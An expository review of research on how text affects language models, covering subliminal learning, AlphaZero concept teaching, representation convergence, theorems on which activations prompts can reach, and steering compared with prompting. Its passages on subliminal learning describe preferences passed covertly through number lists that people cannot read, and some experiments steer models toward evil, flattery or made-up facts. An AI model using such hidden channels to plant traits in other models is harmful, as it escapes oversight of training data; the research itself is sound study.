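Text can also affect a model in ways that no reader could work out from the words. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported one such effect, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any reply that contains anything else and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5 7B, but it occurs mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model.

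Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single vector, the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the students hardly picked up the preference. When they added the vector instead of giving the instruction, the students did pick it up. Training shifted the students' activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

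The vector makes a model more likely to mention cats, but it also slightly changes which digits the model predicts. Suppose it raises the probability of a 7 at some point in a list from 10% to 11%, and makes thousands of equally small changes elsewhere. A student model can match many of these changes at once by learning to add the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In another model, the vector for cats has different effects on digits, so training on the same numbers doesn't produce the preference. Consistent with this, steering the open model OLMo 3 with its own vectors made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same preferences.

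The effect is fragile and depends on both the training method and the prompt. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by keeping the original weights and adding a correction built from two small matrices. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of these matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The original model did so in 8.9%. Ordinary training is therefore much less likely to spread preferences in this way than the first reports suggested, although OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

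The preferences have ordinary names, even though people can't read the pattern in the number lists that pass them on. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student model that had learned a preference from number lists also showed it in images. Researchers ranked 12,688 English words by how well they matched the change in each student's weights. For every student with one of the six main preferences, the word for that preference ranked in the top ten.

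The pattern may also encode something less specific than one animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also came to prefer similar animals, cities or colours, and that their preference for these often increased more than their preference for the teacher's favourite.

Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too. So text can push a model towards a state that nobody has a word for. But a random vector has no known use to the model, so it is hard to justify calling it a concept.

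### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Concepts that help a system outperform every person are more interesting. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that strong players might not have.

Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred with the activations z⁻ along a worse one. They looked for a vector v that explained the choice:

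minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Minimising ‖v‖₁ leaves most coordinates of v at zero, which makes v more likely to represent a single concept. When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

They then discarded most of the vectors. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested that version on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To check whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild its vector from the network's activations on human games and on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

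Four leading grandmasters took part in the final test. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. Together, they gave about 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterwards.

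This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may have improved because they learned to expect AlphaZero's general style, or because the later puzzles were easier. Results also varied between concepts. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards. Another found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, then missed its move in a similar puzzle after the lesson.

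The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a name or definition for any concept, yet they could discuss what they had seen in ordinary chess terms. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop before retreating it, to provoke a pawn move that would later make a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but afterwards called AlphaZero's move clever and explained which weakness it created. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how much weight it gives to each idea in a position. If so, the new part was the judgement about when an idea applies, which can be put into words, though not easily into a short rule.

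### Will models and people converge?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that systems that surpass people will have more concepts that people lack, and they reject the opposing view that such differences will shrink as models improve. The best-known case for that view is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They propose that networks trained on different data, such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall; text and images correspond to the shadows. The related natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner would settle on the same concepts.

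Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that the language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. If two matched, the score for that picture was 0.2. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, up to 0.16. In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that performed well on many tasks were more similar to one another.

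They suggest several reasons for this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that in an idealised world, certain learners end up with

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where f(a) is the vector for a and P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring close together. Things that often occur together therefore get similar vectors, whether the learner works from pictures or words. Colours offer some support, since their co-occurrence in text and in images gives roughly the same layout, which also resembles how people perceive them.

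The proof assumes that each event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, which isn't true of real pictures and sentences. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not capture the experience of a solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. They also leave open whether a score of 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

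Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the agreement between image models and language models is mostly coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicles. With millions of items, the nearest neighbours in an image model can be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make of car. For one pair of models, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that both used text or both used images still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the two kinds of model do organise details differently. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew.

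More detailed captions helped, but going beyond 100 to 250 words added little. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models. Those that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer agreed better with image models, though the trend partly continued for scores on tests closer to predicting text.

Some earlier evidence for convergence was an artifact of how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several common measures give higher scores to models with longer activation vectors, even when the models' representations are unrelated. Deeper models also score higher, because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring how much similarity remained by chance.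 After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that each neighbourhood again covered about 1% of the collection, so this agreement is coarse too.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained models were (0.612). This suggests that much of the similarity comes from sharing a design. But Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, is inflated, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact difference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers still disagree about what models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar patterns of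 activity may be chance correlations, and that knowing what a state represents requires looking at how the system uses it.

Many everyday nouns, such as "car" and "lemon", mark the kind of coarse distinction that text and image models have in common. It is therefore plausible that models have roughly the concepts these words express, and that new words would help mainly with finer distinctions. But most of these studies compare models with one another. Even if all models made exactly the same distinctions, some might be distinctions that people don't make.

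If no word captures a distinction, someone can try teaching it to a model with examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash learned most of the behaviours it was tested on from ten examples each, and the grandmasters improved after four puzzles per concept, both without being given a definition.

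## Are there internal states that no prompt can produce?

A trained new word gives a model an input vector that no ordinary token has, and steering adds a vector directly to the model's activations. Either method might put a model into states that no ordinary prompt can produce. Since 2023, researchers have proved a good deal about which states and outputs a prompt can produce.

### Counting bits

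Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits. One of its activations is a vector of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens. There are about 2¹⁷⁰ possible ten-token prompts and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible vectors, so short prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the vectors.

This comparison doesn't show whether there are behaviours that short prompts can't produce. Changing the last bit of some of the 4,096 numbers would give up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ different vectors, and nearly all of them would probably lead to the same next word. Prompts can also be as long as about 128,000 tokens in this Llama, which is enough to encode more than two million bits, so the possible prompts far outnumber the possible vectors at any one position. Counting alone therefore can't rule out that every vector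 can be produced by some prompt.

### Different prompts, different activations

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a model's weights start out random, then with probability one, two different prompts give different activations at the last token.

The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. Suppose a model had a single weight w, and its activation was w² for one prompt and 3w − 2 for the other. These are equal only if w is 1 or 2, and a random number from a continuous range has zero probability of being either. Real transformers have billions of weights, but the same reasoning works if their parts are smooth enough. The distance is then either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different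 activations rules out the first possibility, and the researchers constructed one in which an attention head attends to the first token where the prompts differ. They also proved that a training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but can't collapse a region with volume into a set with none, so training almost surely doesn't make the two activations equal.

The researchers then compared the activations from 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches in any model they tested. They counted a pair as a match if the distance was under 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but in 16-bit arithmetic some prompts must produce the same activation, because there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than 65,536-bit vectors. The researchers found no such prompts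 in their tests, even in models whose weights they had rounded to four bits.

The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at every token position. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the matching activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens.

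Some activations may have no prompt that produces them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only in a restricted sense, because one can work back to an input from an activation it produced, but not from an arbitrary vector.

### If the inputs didn't have to be tokens

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a transformer can produce any activations if its input vectors can be chosen freely. In most current models, each block computes x + f(norm(x)), where x is the input and norm rescales x to within a fixed size. This means f can add only a limited amount, however large x is. For example, if x were a single number, the block might compute x + 5 sin x. As x goes from very negative to very positive, so does the result, and because it never jumps, it takes every value in between.

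With more dimensions, the argument needs a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. To produce a target y, we need an input x that equals y − f(norm(x)). The values of this expression always stay within some ball. Brouwer proved that any continuous map from a ball into itself sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the input we need. Since this works for every block, it works for the whole stack.

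Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the theorem by finding input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer spell out a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which could not have been in its training data. They stress that the theorem doesn't directly cover prompts, because prompts supply only vectors from the embedding table. So if no prompt can produce certain activations, the limited choice of input vectors is the reason, not anything the layers do.

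### Why steered activations have no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether any prompt can reproduce the activations that steering creates. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Even with no maximum, the prompts could be numbered one, two, three and so on, so the points would still take up no volume. Steering moves an activation away from one of these points, and unless it lands exactly on another, no prompt produces the same activation.

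Mishra and colleagues proved that this almost never happens, using the same method as Nikolaou and colleagues. They considered three kinds of steering vector:

- **A random vector** has zero probability of landing on an activation that some prompt produces.
- **A difference of averages**, the usual kind, isn't random, because researchers calculate it from the model's own activations. With one prompt on each side it could land exactly on a reachable point, since r(A) + [r(B) − r(A)] = r(B), where r(A) is the activation for prompt A. With at least two prompts on each side, an exact match again has probability zero.
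- **A vector chosen to force a match** can succeed at one token position, but the activations almost surely differ at the next one.

For the difference of averages, the proof also assumes that no position has the same token in all the prompts on one side. Chat software usually begins every prompt with the same special tokens, so this assumption is often false, though a weaker one would probably be enough.

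The researchers also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One of their steering vectors gave the model an "evil" persona. When asked how to get ahead in a career, the steered Llama model advised against wasting time on mediocre people. The researchers ran SipIt on the steered activations, and it failed at the first token for every prompt and every model. With ordinary activations, the distance for the right token was close to zero, but with steered ones even the closest token was far away. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. Without steering, the model answered that prompt with ordinary advice, such as setting clear goals.

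SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original, so it would not find a prompt that added an instruction before the question. The researchers therefore put up to 64 examples of a steered model's replies before a question and measured how far the activations at the question and reply were from the steered ones. In the Llama model, the distance grew as they added examples, although with 32 or 64 examples the model often behaved much as it did under steering. In the other two models, the distance hardly changed. They conclude that examples and steering achieve similar results by different means. This is plausible, but the baseline had no examples, so part of the increase may come from having a longer text before the question. Unrelated examples of the same length would have been a better baseline.

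### How close is close enough?

An exact match is a very strict requirement. Suppose we steer a model with a random vector so short that it changes each activation only in the ninth decimal place. The theorem still applies, so no prompt produces exactly these activations, yet the model would behave as it did before. In our first example, where "1" had a probability of 0.867, even a change of 0.01 in the leading score would move that probability by only about 0.001.

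The reachable points can be close together even though they have no volume. The fractions, for example, take up no length on the number line, but there is one as close as we like to any number. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether prompts can produce activations similarly close to steered ones. Their proof is about activations, so their statement that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour goes beyond what they proved.

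In one of their own smaller tests, they showed the Llama model a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, but its activations didn't match the steered ones. This shows that the same words can come from different activations. It doesn't show that a prompt can do everything steering does, because copying a reply is much easier than coming up with it.

Mishra and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn that successful steering doesn't prove that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. To find out whether one can, researchers would need to know how much a difference in activations matters. They could compare the next-word probabilities that two activations lead to, or compare the difference with the distance between the activations for two paraphrases of the same request. A prompt may also need to match only the part of an activation that later layers use.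 In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, swapping a small part of the activation was often enough to change the answer.

### What trained inputs can change

Soft prompts, the trained input vectors that developers place before the user's text, fall between text and steering in the internal states they can produce. An ordinary prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors all come from the embedding table. Prefix-tuning, which Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), also supplies trained vectors at those positions in every later layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that every soft prompt can be rewritten as a prefix with the same effect, provided the model keeps the position numbers of the user's text the same. But many prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt, and Li and Liang got much worse results when they trained only the input vectors.

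Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what such a prefix can do within one attention layer. Suppose that, when processing the word "tomato", an attention head gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "red" and 10% to "the". If a prefix vector attracts half of the attention, these shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, but their ratios stay the same. The softmax divides every weight by a common total, and the prefix only makes that total larger. If the head's output was t, it becomes

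t′ = a · W s + (1 − a) · t,

where s is the prefix vector, W is the matrix that determines what the head copies from each position, and a is the share of attention on the prefix. The prefix therefore pulls the output towards a fixed vector, W s, much as steering would. The text affects only how hard it pulls. With several prefix vectors, the pull can be towards any mixture of several fixed vectors, though in practice the mixture hardly varied from one text to another.

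The same limit applies to a written instruction, but it is strict only in the first layer. By the second layer, the instruction has changed the vectors for "tomato" and "salad", so the attention between them can change too. Petrov and colleagues showed, for a simplified model, that this indirect effect can still achieve less than retraining the weights.

They tested the idea on small transformers. One had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a prefix gave 0%, because the attention head kept attending to the smallest digits first. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 and adding 2) and performed one at random each time. A prefix could make it do any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

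With a trained prefix, a larger model trained on the same four tasks could also sort and then add 1, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurs. This wasn't because the prefix had too few trained values, since a weight update with exactly as many values reached 92% on the same task in a similar model.

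These results suggest that prompts and prefixes select and combine abilities a model already has. Petrov and colleagues note that they studied mostly toy problems, and that a large model has far more abilities to combine. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of their explanation. In large language models, prefixes changed the attention pattern considerably but still performed badly, so an inability to change attention can't be the main reason they fail. The paper attributes the failures more to length, because a prefix that is short compared with the user's text has little influence, while a long one can leave the text with too little.

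Pretraining also limits how a model responds to later input. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) examines a model trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. Suppose the model is then used on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. During a long run of heads, the best predictor would never put the chance of heads above 80%, but the model's estimate would keep climbing towards 100%. A prompt of earlier flips could delay this but not prevent it. Soft prompts improved the model's predictions for such a pair of coins but couldn't make them optimal.

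### Universal in principle

In apparent contrast, other theorems show that the right prompt can make a transformer do almost anything. Petrov and colleagues proved one of these themselves. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and every question and every answer is a single token. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign answers to questions, but a one-token prompt has only three possible values, so it can select at most three of these assignments. A single trained vector can select any of the 27. For example, the vector (2/3, 3/3, 1/3) could assign answers 2, 3 and 1 to the three questions, in a transformer built to look up the coordinate for each question.

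Real models can also produce more continuations from a single input vector than from a single token. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, without searching exhaustively. Longer prompts might well produce many of these too.

Their follow-up, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), proves that a prefix for a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The head can work like a table of stored values. For a function on a circle, for example, the table could store the function's value at every degree. Given an input at 42.3 degrees, the head would attend mainly to the nearest entries and return a value close to theirs. *Ask, and it shall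 be given* proves a similar result for text, showing that one transformer of fixed size can compute anything a computer can if the prompt contains the right program.

These theorems show only that some transformer with weights designed for the purpose has this ability, not that Llama or Claude does. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that soft prompts are universal for well-chosen transformers, but also that there are small datasets that a given single-layer transformer cannot learn from a soft prompt of any length. Even where a suitable prompt exists, it may be impractically long. According to *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, the number of trained vectors that a one-layer transformer needs to memorise any dataset can grow exponentially with the length of the sequences and the precision required.

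### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, studies which states of a system an operator can bring about. Two papers applied it to language models. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is a prompt that makes the model almost certain to produce it within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the reachable set for a fixed piece of text as all the outputs that the model can be made to produce by adding control tokens. In experiments with passages from Wikipedia, short control prompts could make the model produce even some of the tokens that were least likely without them.

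So a prompt may still be able to produce an output that has a low probability. Models can often repeat a text on request, so most short outputs are probably reachable. Using one prompt to control a model's responses to many different inputs is much harder. Suppose a company wants a model to give an arbitrary one-token label to each of 1,000 product codes. At 17 bits per token, the full list of labels can carry 17,000 bits, so for nearly all possible lists the prompt needs at least 1,000 tokens. A shorter prompt can work only if the labels follow a pattern that the model can work out.

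*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several further limits on prompts made of real tokens. If an answer is much longer than the prompt, adding the prompt hardly changes the model's average penalty per token for predicting that answer. Yu, Liu and colleagues conclude that short prompts do little for long tasks. But a prompt can have a large effect on a reply even if the average penalty barely changes. Suppose the instruction "Reply in French" raises the probability of a particular kind of 10,000-token reply from one in a million to one half. That lowers the total penalty by about 13, which is only 0.0013 per token. The instruction mainly has to influence the first few words, because once the reply has begun in French, the model will usually continue in French anyway.

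Yu and colleagues also prove that, with a long enough prompt, a model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. This happens because a model with fixed weights can favour one token over another only up to some limit, so enough prompt tokens will outweigh the question. The theorem doesn't give this number. If each token of a ten-token question received 22,000 times as much attention as an ordinary token, the question would still get half of the attention with a prompt of 220,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping prompt length proportional to answer length, and prove that for some transformers this avoids both problems.

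Even when a good prompt exists, finding it can also be impractical. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length does a given job is NP-complete, even when the job is to produce one answer to one question. So a proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Many requests are easy because people just ask for what they want. But if an automated search finds no prompt that reproduces some steered behaviour, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

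## How well do instructions control a model in practice?

Most people write down what they want and see whether the model does it, without searching for the best possible prompt. Researchers have compared these plain instructions with direct changes to a model's activations or weights, and have measured what an instruction changes inside the model.

### Words against vectors

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways to make two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, work a given concept into their answers to ordinary requests. A recipe, for example, might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. For prompting, they put an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model, before the request. For most other methods, they used 72 example replies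 with the concept and 72 without it to calculate a steering vector or retrain the model. They took the concepts from the automatically generated English labels of sparse autoencoder features, so they could also steer with the labelled features themselves.

A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it answered the request (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

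score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0, as when a reply praises the bridge but leaves out the recipe. Most of the methods can also detect whether a text contains the concept. The researchers scored this detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
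| Small trained changes to activations (LoReFT) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Small trained changes to weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Vector trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest in both models, and its lead was much larger in the bigger one. In the 2B model, prompting scored about 0.7 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at its better layer. In the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 stayed at 0.63. Even 1.07 is only about half the maximum, so the instructions often failed too.

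The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but was one of the worst at steering, so finding where a model represents a concept is evidently a different problem from getting the model to act on it.

AxBench can only test concepts that English can describe, because every target starts as an English label and the judge checks the reply against that label. It shows that instructions are good at getting a model to do things that people can state, but not whether vectors can produce anything that instructions don't. It may also overrate steering, because, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out, it measures side effects only by fluency and by how well the reply follows the request.

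Bad labels explain part of the sparse autoencoders' poor result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each feature. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score, and equalled it on several forums. Prompting also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler, and stayed ahead.

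### Broad traits and exact words

The comparison also depends on how specific the target is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked for the same quality at three levels of detail. The broadest request might be for enthusiasm, the next for celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest for the word "hooray". They scored the results with a harmonic mean like AxBench's, but on a scale from 0 to 4. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored around 3 at every level. The best of the trained vectors fell from 2.94 at the broadest level to 1.72 at the narrowest, and the vector computed as a simple difference between averages fell from 2.76 to 0.07.

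One likely reason is that an instruction to say "hooray" contains the word, so attention can copy it into the reply wherever it fits. A vector averaged over whole replies contains very little information about any single word.

For broad traits, steering vectors can now do better than short prompts. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tried to filter steering vectors by keeping only directions along which examples of the target vary and examples of other concepts don't. They tested this on a training set built so that about 90% of the examples shared a topic. The unfiltered vector pointed mostly towards that topic (cosine 0.85), and its AxBench score fell by 46%. The filtered vector was almost at right angles to the topic, and its score fell by only 12%.

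Prompting still led on AxBench, by 0.97 to 0.78 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the cleaned vectors were better at making models express an emotion, with 80 points out of 100 against 66 in Qwen3 8B and 89 against 77 in Gemma 2 9B. They also did better on a test of truthfulness, which multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones:

| Model | No steering | Prompt | Cleaned vector |
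|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 58.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |

Gemma did worse with the prompt than without it, perhaps because the prompt made its answers more cautious and so less informative. The vector's success suggests that Gemma represents a difference between true and false answers that the prompt didn't bring out. But the researchers tuned the vector's settings for each concept, while the prompts were short and fixed. A carefully written prompt would have made the comparison fairer. The vector may also have picked up the style of the test's correct answers.

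### Steering that copies a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a successful instruction does to the activations and whether steering could do the same. They told a model to show some trait, such as flattery, and kept its reply. They then ran the model on the same question and the same reply without the instruction. At each token i of the reply, the effect of the instruction is the difference

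Δᵢ = h(instruction + question + reply)ᵢ − h(question + reply)ᵢ.

The reply is identical in both runs, so only the instruction can account for the difference between them, Δᵢ. This difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it works quite differently from a prompt.

The researchers therefore let the strength vary with the activation:

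hᵢ → hᵢ + α · ReLU(w · hᵢ + b) · v,

where v is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how much each token receives. If w · hᵢ + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the model adds 2αv at the first and nothing at the second. In the most successful version, the researchers did this at every layer and trained v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones.

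On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, the imitation method scored 0.871 in the 2B model and 1.120 in the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. An earlier method, *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a second network to turn a written instruction into a matching steering vector, narrowly beat prompting with 0.742 and 1.091. The imitation method beat prompting because its answers included the concept more strongly, but in the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant. It also beat prompting in three other models when the targets were evil, flattery and made-up facts, with equally coherent replies. The gap was about one point out of 100 in two Llama models and 12 points in Qwen2.5 7B.

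Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely the steered activations matched the prompted ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, from layer 10 onwards, the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than activations from a differently worded instruction for the same trait were. This may be partly because the researchers trained on replies to five wordings. The method probably learned something near their average, and an average tends to be closer to each of its members than the members are to one another. Still, steered activations can evidently come as close to prompted ones as a paraphrase does, despite the theorem that they almost never match exactly.

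This method works less well for some instructions. The researchers tried format instructions from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark in which a program can check whether a model followed each instruction. For several types, training hardly reduced the distance to the prompted activations, which suggests that the effect of these instructions doesn't lie along a single direction. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of the instructions when they were in the prompt and 71.9% with the best steering. Five of the 12 types also include a value, such as the number in "Include two sections", and one fixed vector can't distinguish two sections from three. Asking for three sections instead takes a one-word change to the prompt, while steering requires a new vector and usually new examples to make it from.

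### "Do not think about the Golden Gate Bridge"

An instruction can change a model's activations without changing its text, as with the prompt about counting and introspection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* had models copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on something else. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits, the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across several layers partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared in the lens's output.

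They then compared four ways of bringing up the target, each in five to eight wordings. The prompts told the model to concentrate on the target, only mentioned it, said it was irrelevant to the task, or said "whatever you do, do not think about" it. For categories such as fruit and for sums, just mentioning the target brought it to the top of the lens in most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Forbidding the thought left the target at about the same level as mentioning it. Calling the target irrelevant pushed it clearly below that level in every model, though not to zero.

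The researchers compare this with the white bear effect in people. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear, but it still came to mind more than once a minute. The resemblance depends on the baseline. The model represents a forbidden concept far more often than after a prompt that never mentions it, but no more often than after a prompt that mentions it in passing. The model has to process the words "Golden Gate Bridge" to follow the instruction, and that alone may account for the effect. In some of these trials, the lens also showed "damn" and words for failure next to the forbidden concept, so the model may also represent its failure to follow the instruction.

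It isn't clear why "irrelevant" works better than "do not think". A model could learn from text that people often go on to discuss something after writing "do not think about" it, but usually drop something they have called irrelevant. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

### What an instruction leaves unchanged

These results concern the workspace, the small part of the activations that a model can report and reason with. In an appendix, the same researchers tested whether instructions also change the rest of the activations. They gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They also told it to imagine present-tense sentences in the past tense, nouns as verbs, and lowercase words in capitals. They used 24 texts of each kind.

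They took two measurements at the tokens of the text itself. The first was how strongly the lens vectors for the property's name, such as "Python", were active. The second was the response of a probe for the property, made from the average difference between texts that really had it and texts that didn't. They removed the workspace part from this probe so that it would respond only to what lay outside the workspace. They then compared both measurements with those for texts that had the property, such as real Python code.

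| | Name of the property in the workspace | Property outside the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| The model is told to imagine it | Typically up by several standard deviations | Within about one standard deviation of the baseline |
| The text really has it | Up for some properties but not others | Up by three to six standard deviations |

A real past-tense sentence also produced the opposite disagreement between the two measurements. It raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

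I think this is the most direct evidence so far on how deeply instructions affect a model. The instruction put a label on the code without making the model process it as Python. This is probably what we should want, since a model that lost track of the code's real language would struggle to translate the code or find its bugs.

The test used only one probe direction for each property, so it could have missed other changes that the instruction made outside the workspace. A probe built from real Python and JavaScript also partly detects the tokens themselves, which an instruction can't alter once they are in the text. In addition, the model was imagining something false. If a prompt contained only the word "pain", which is ambiguous on its own, an instruction saying that the word was French could well change its representation from suffering to bread. Finally, the measurements cover only text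 that the model reads. When the model writes a reply, an instruction can change the tokens and therefore everything the model computes from them.
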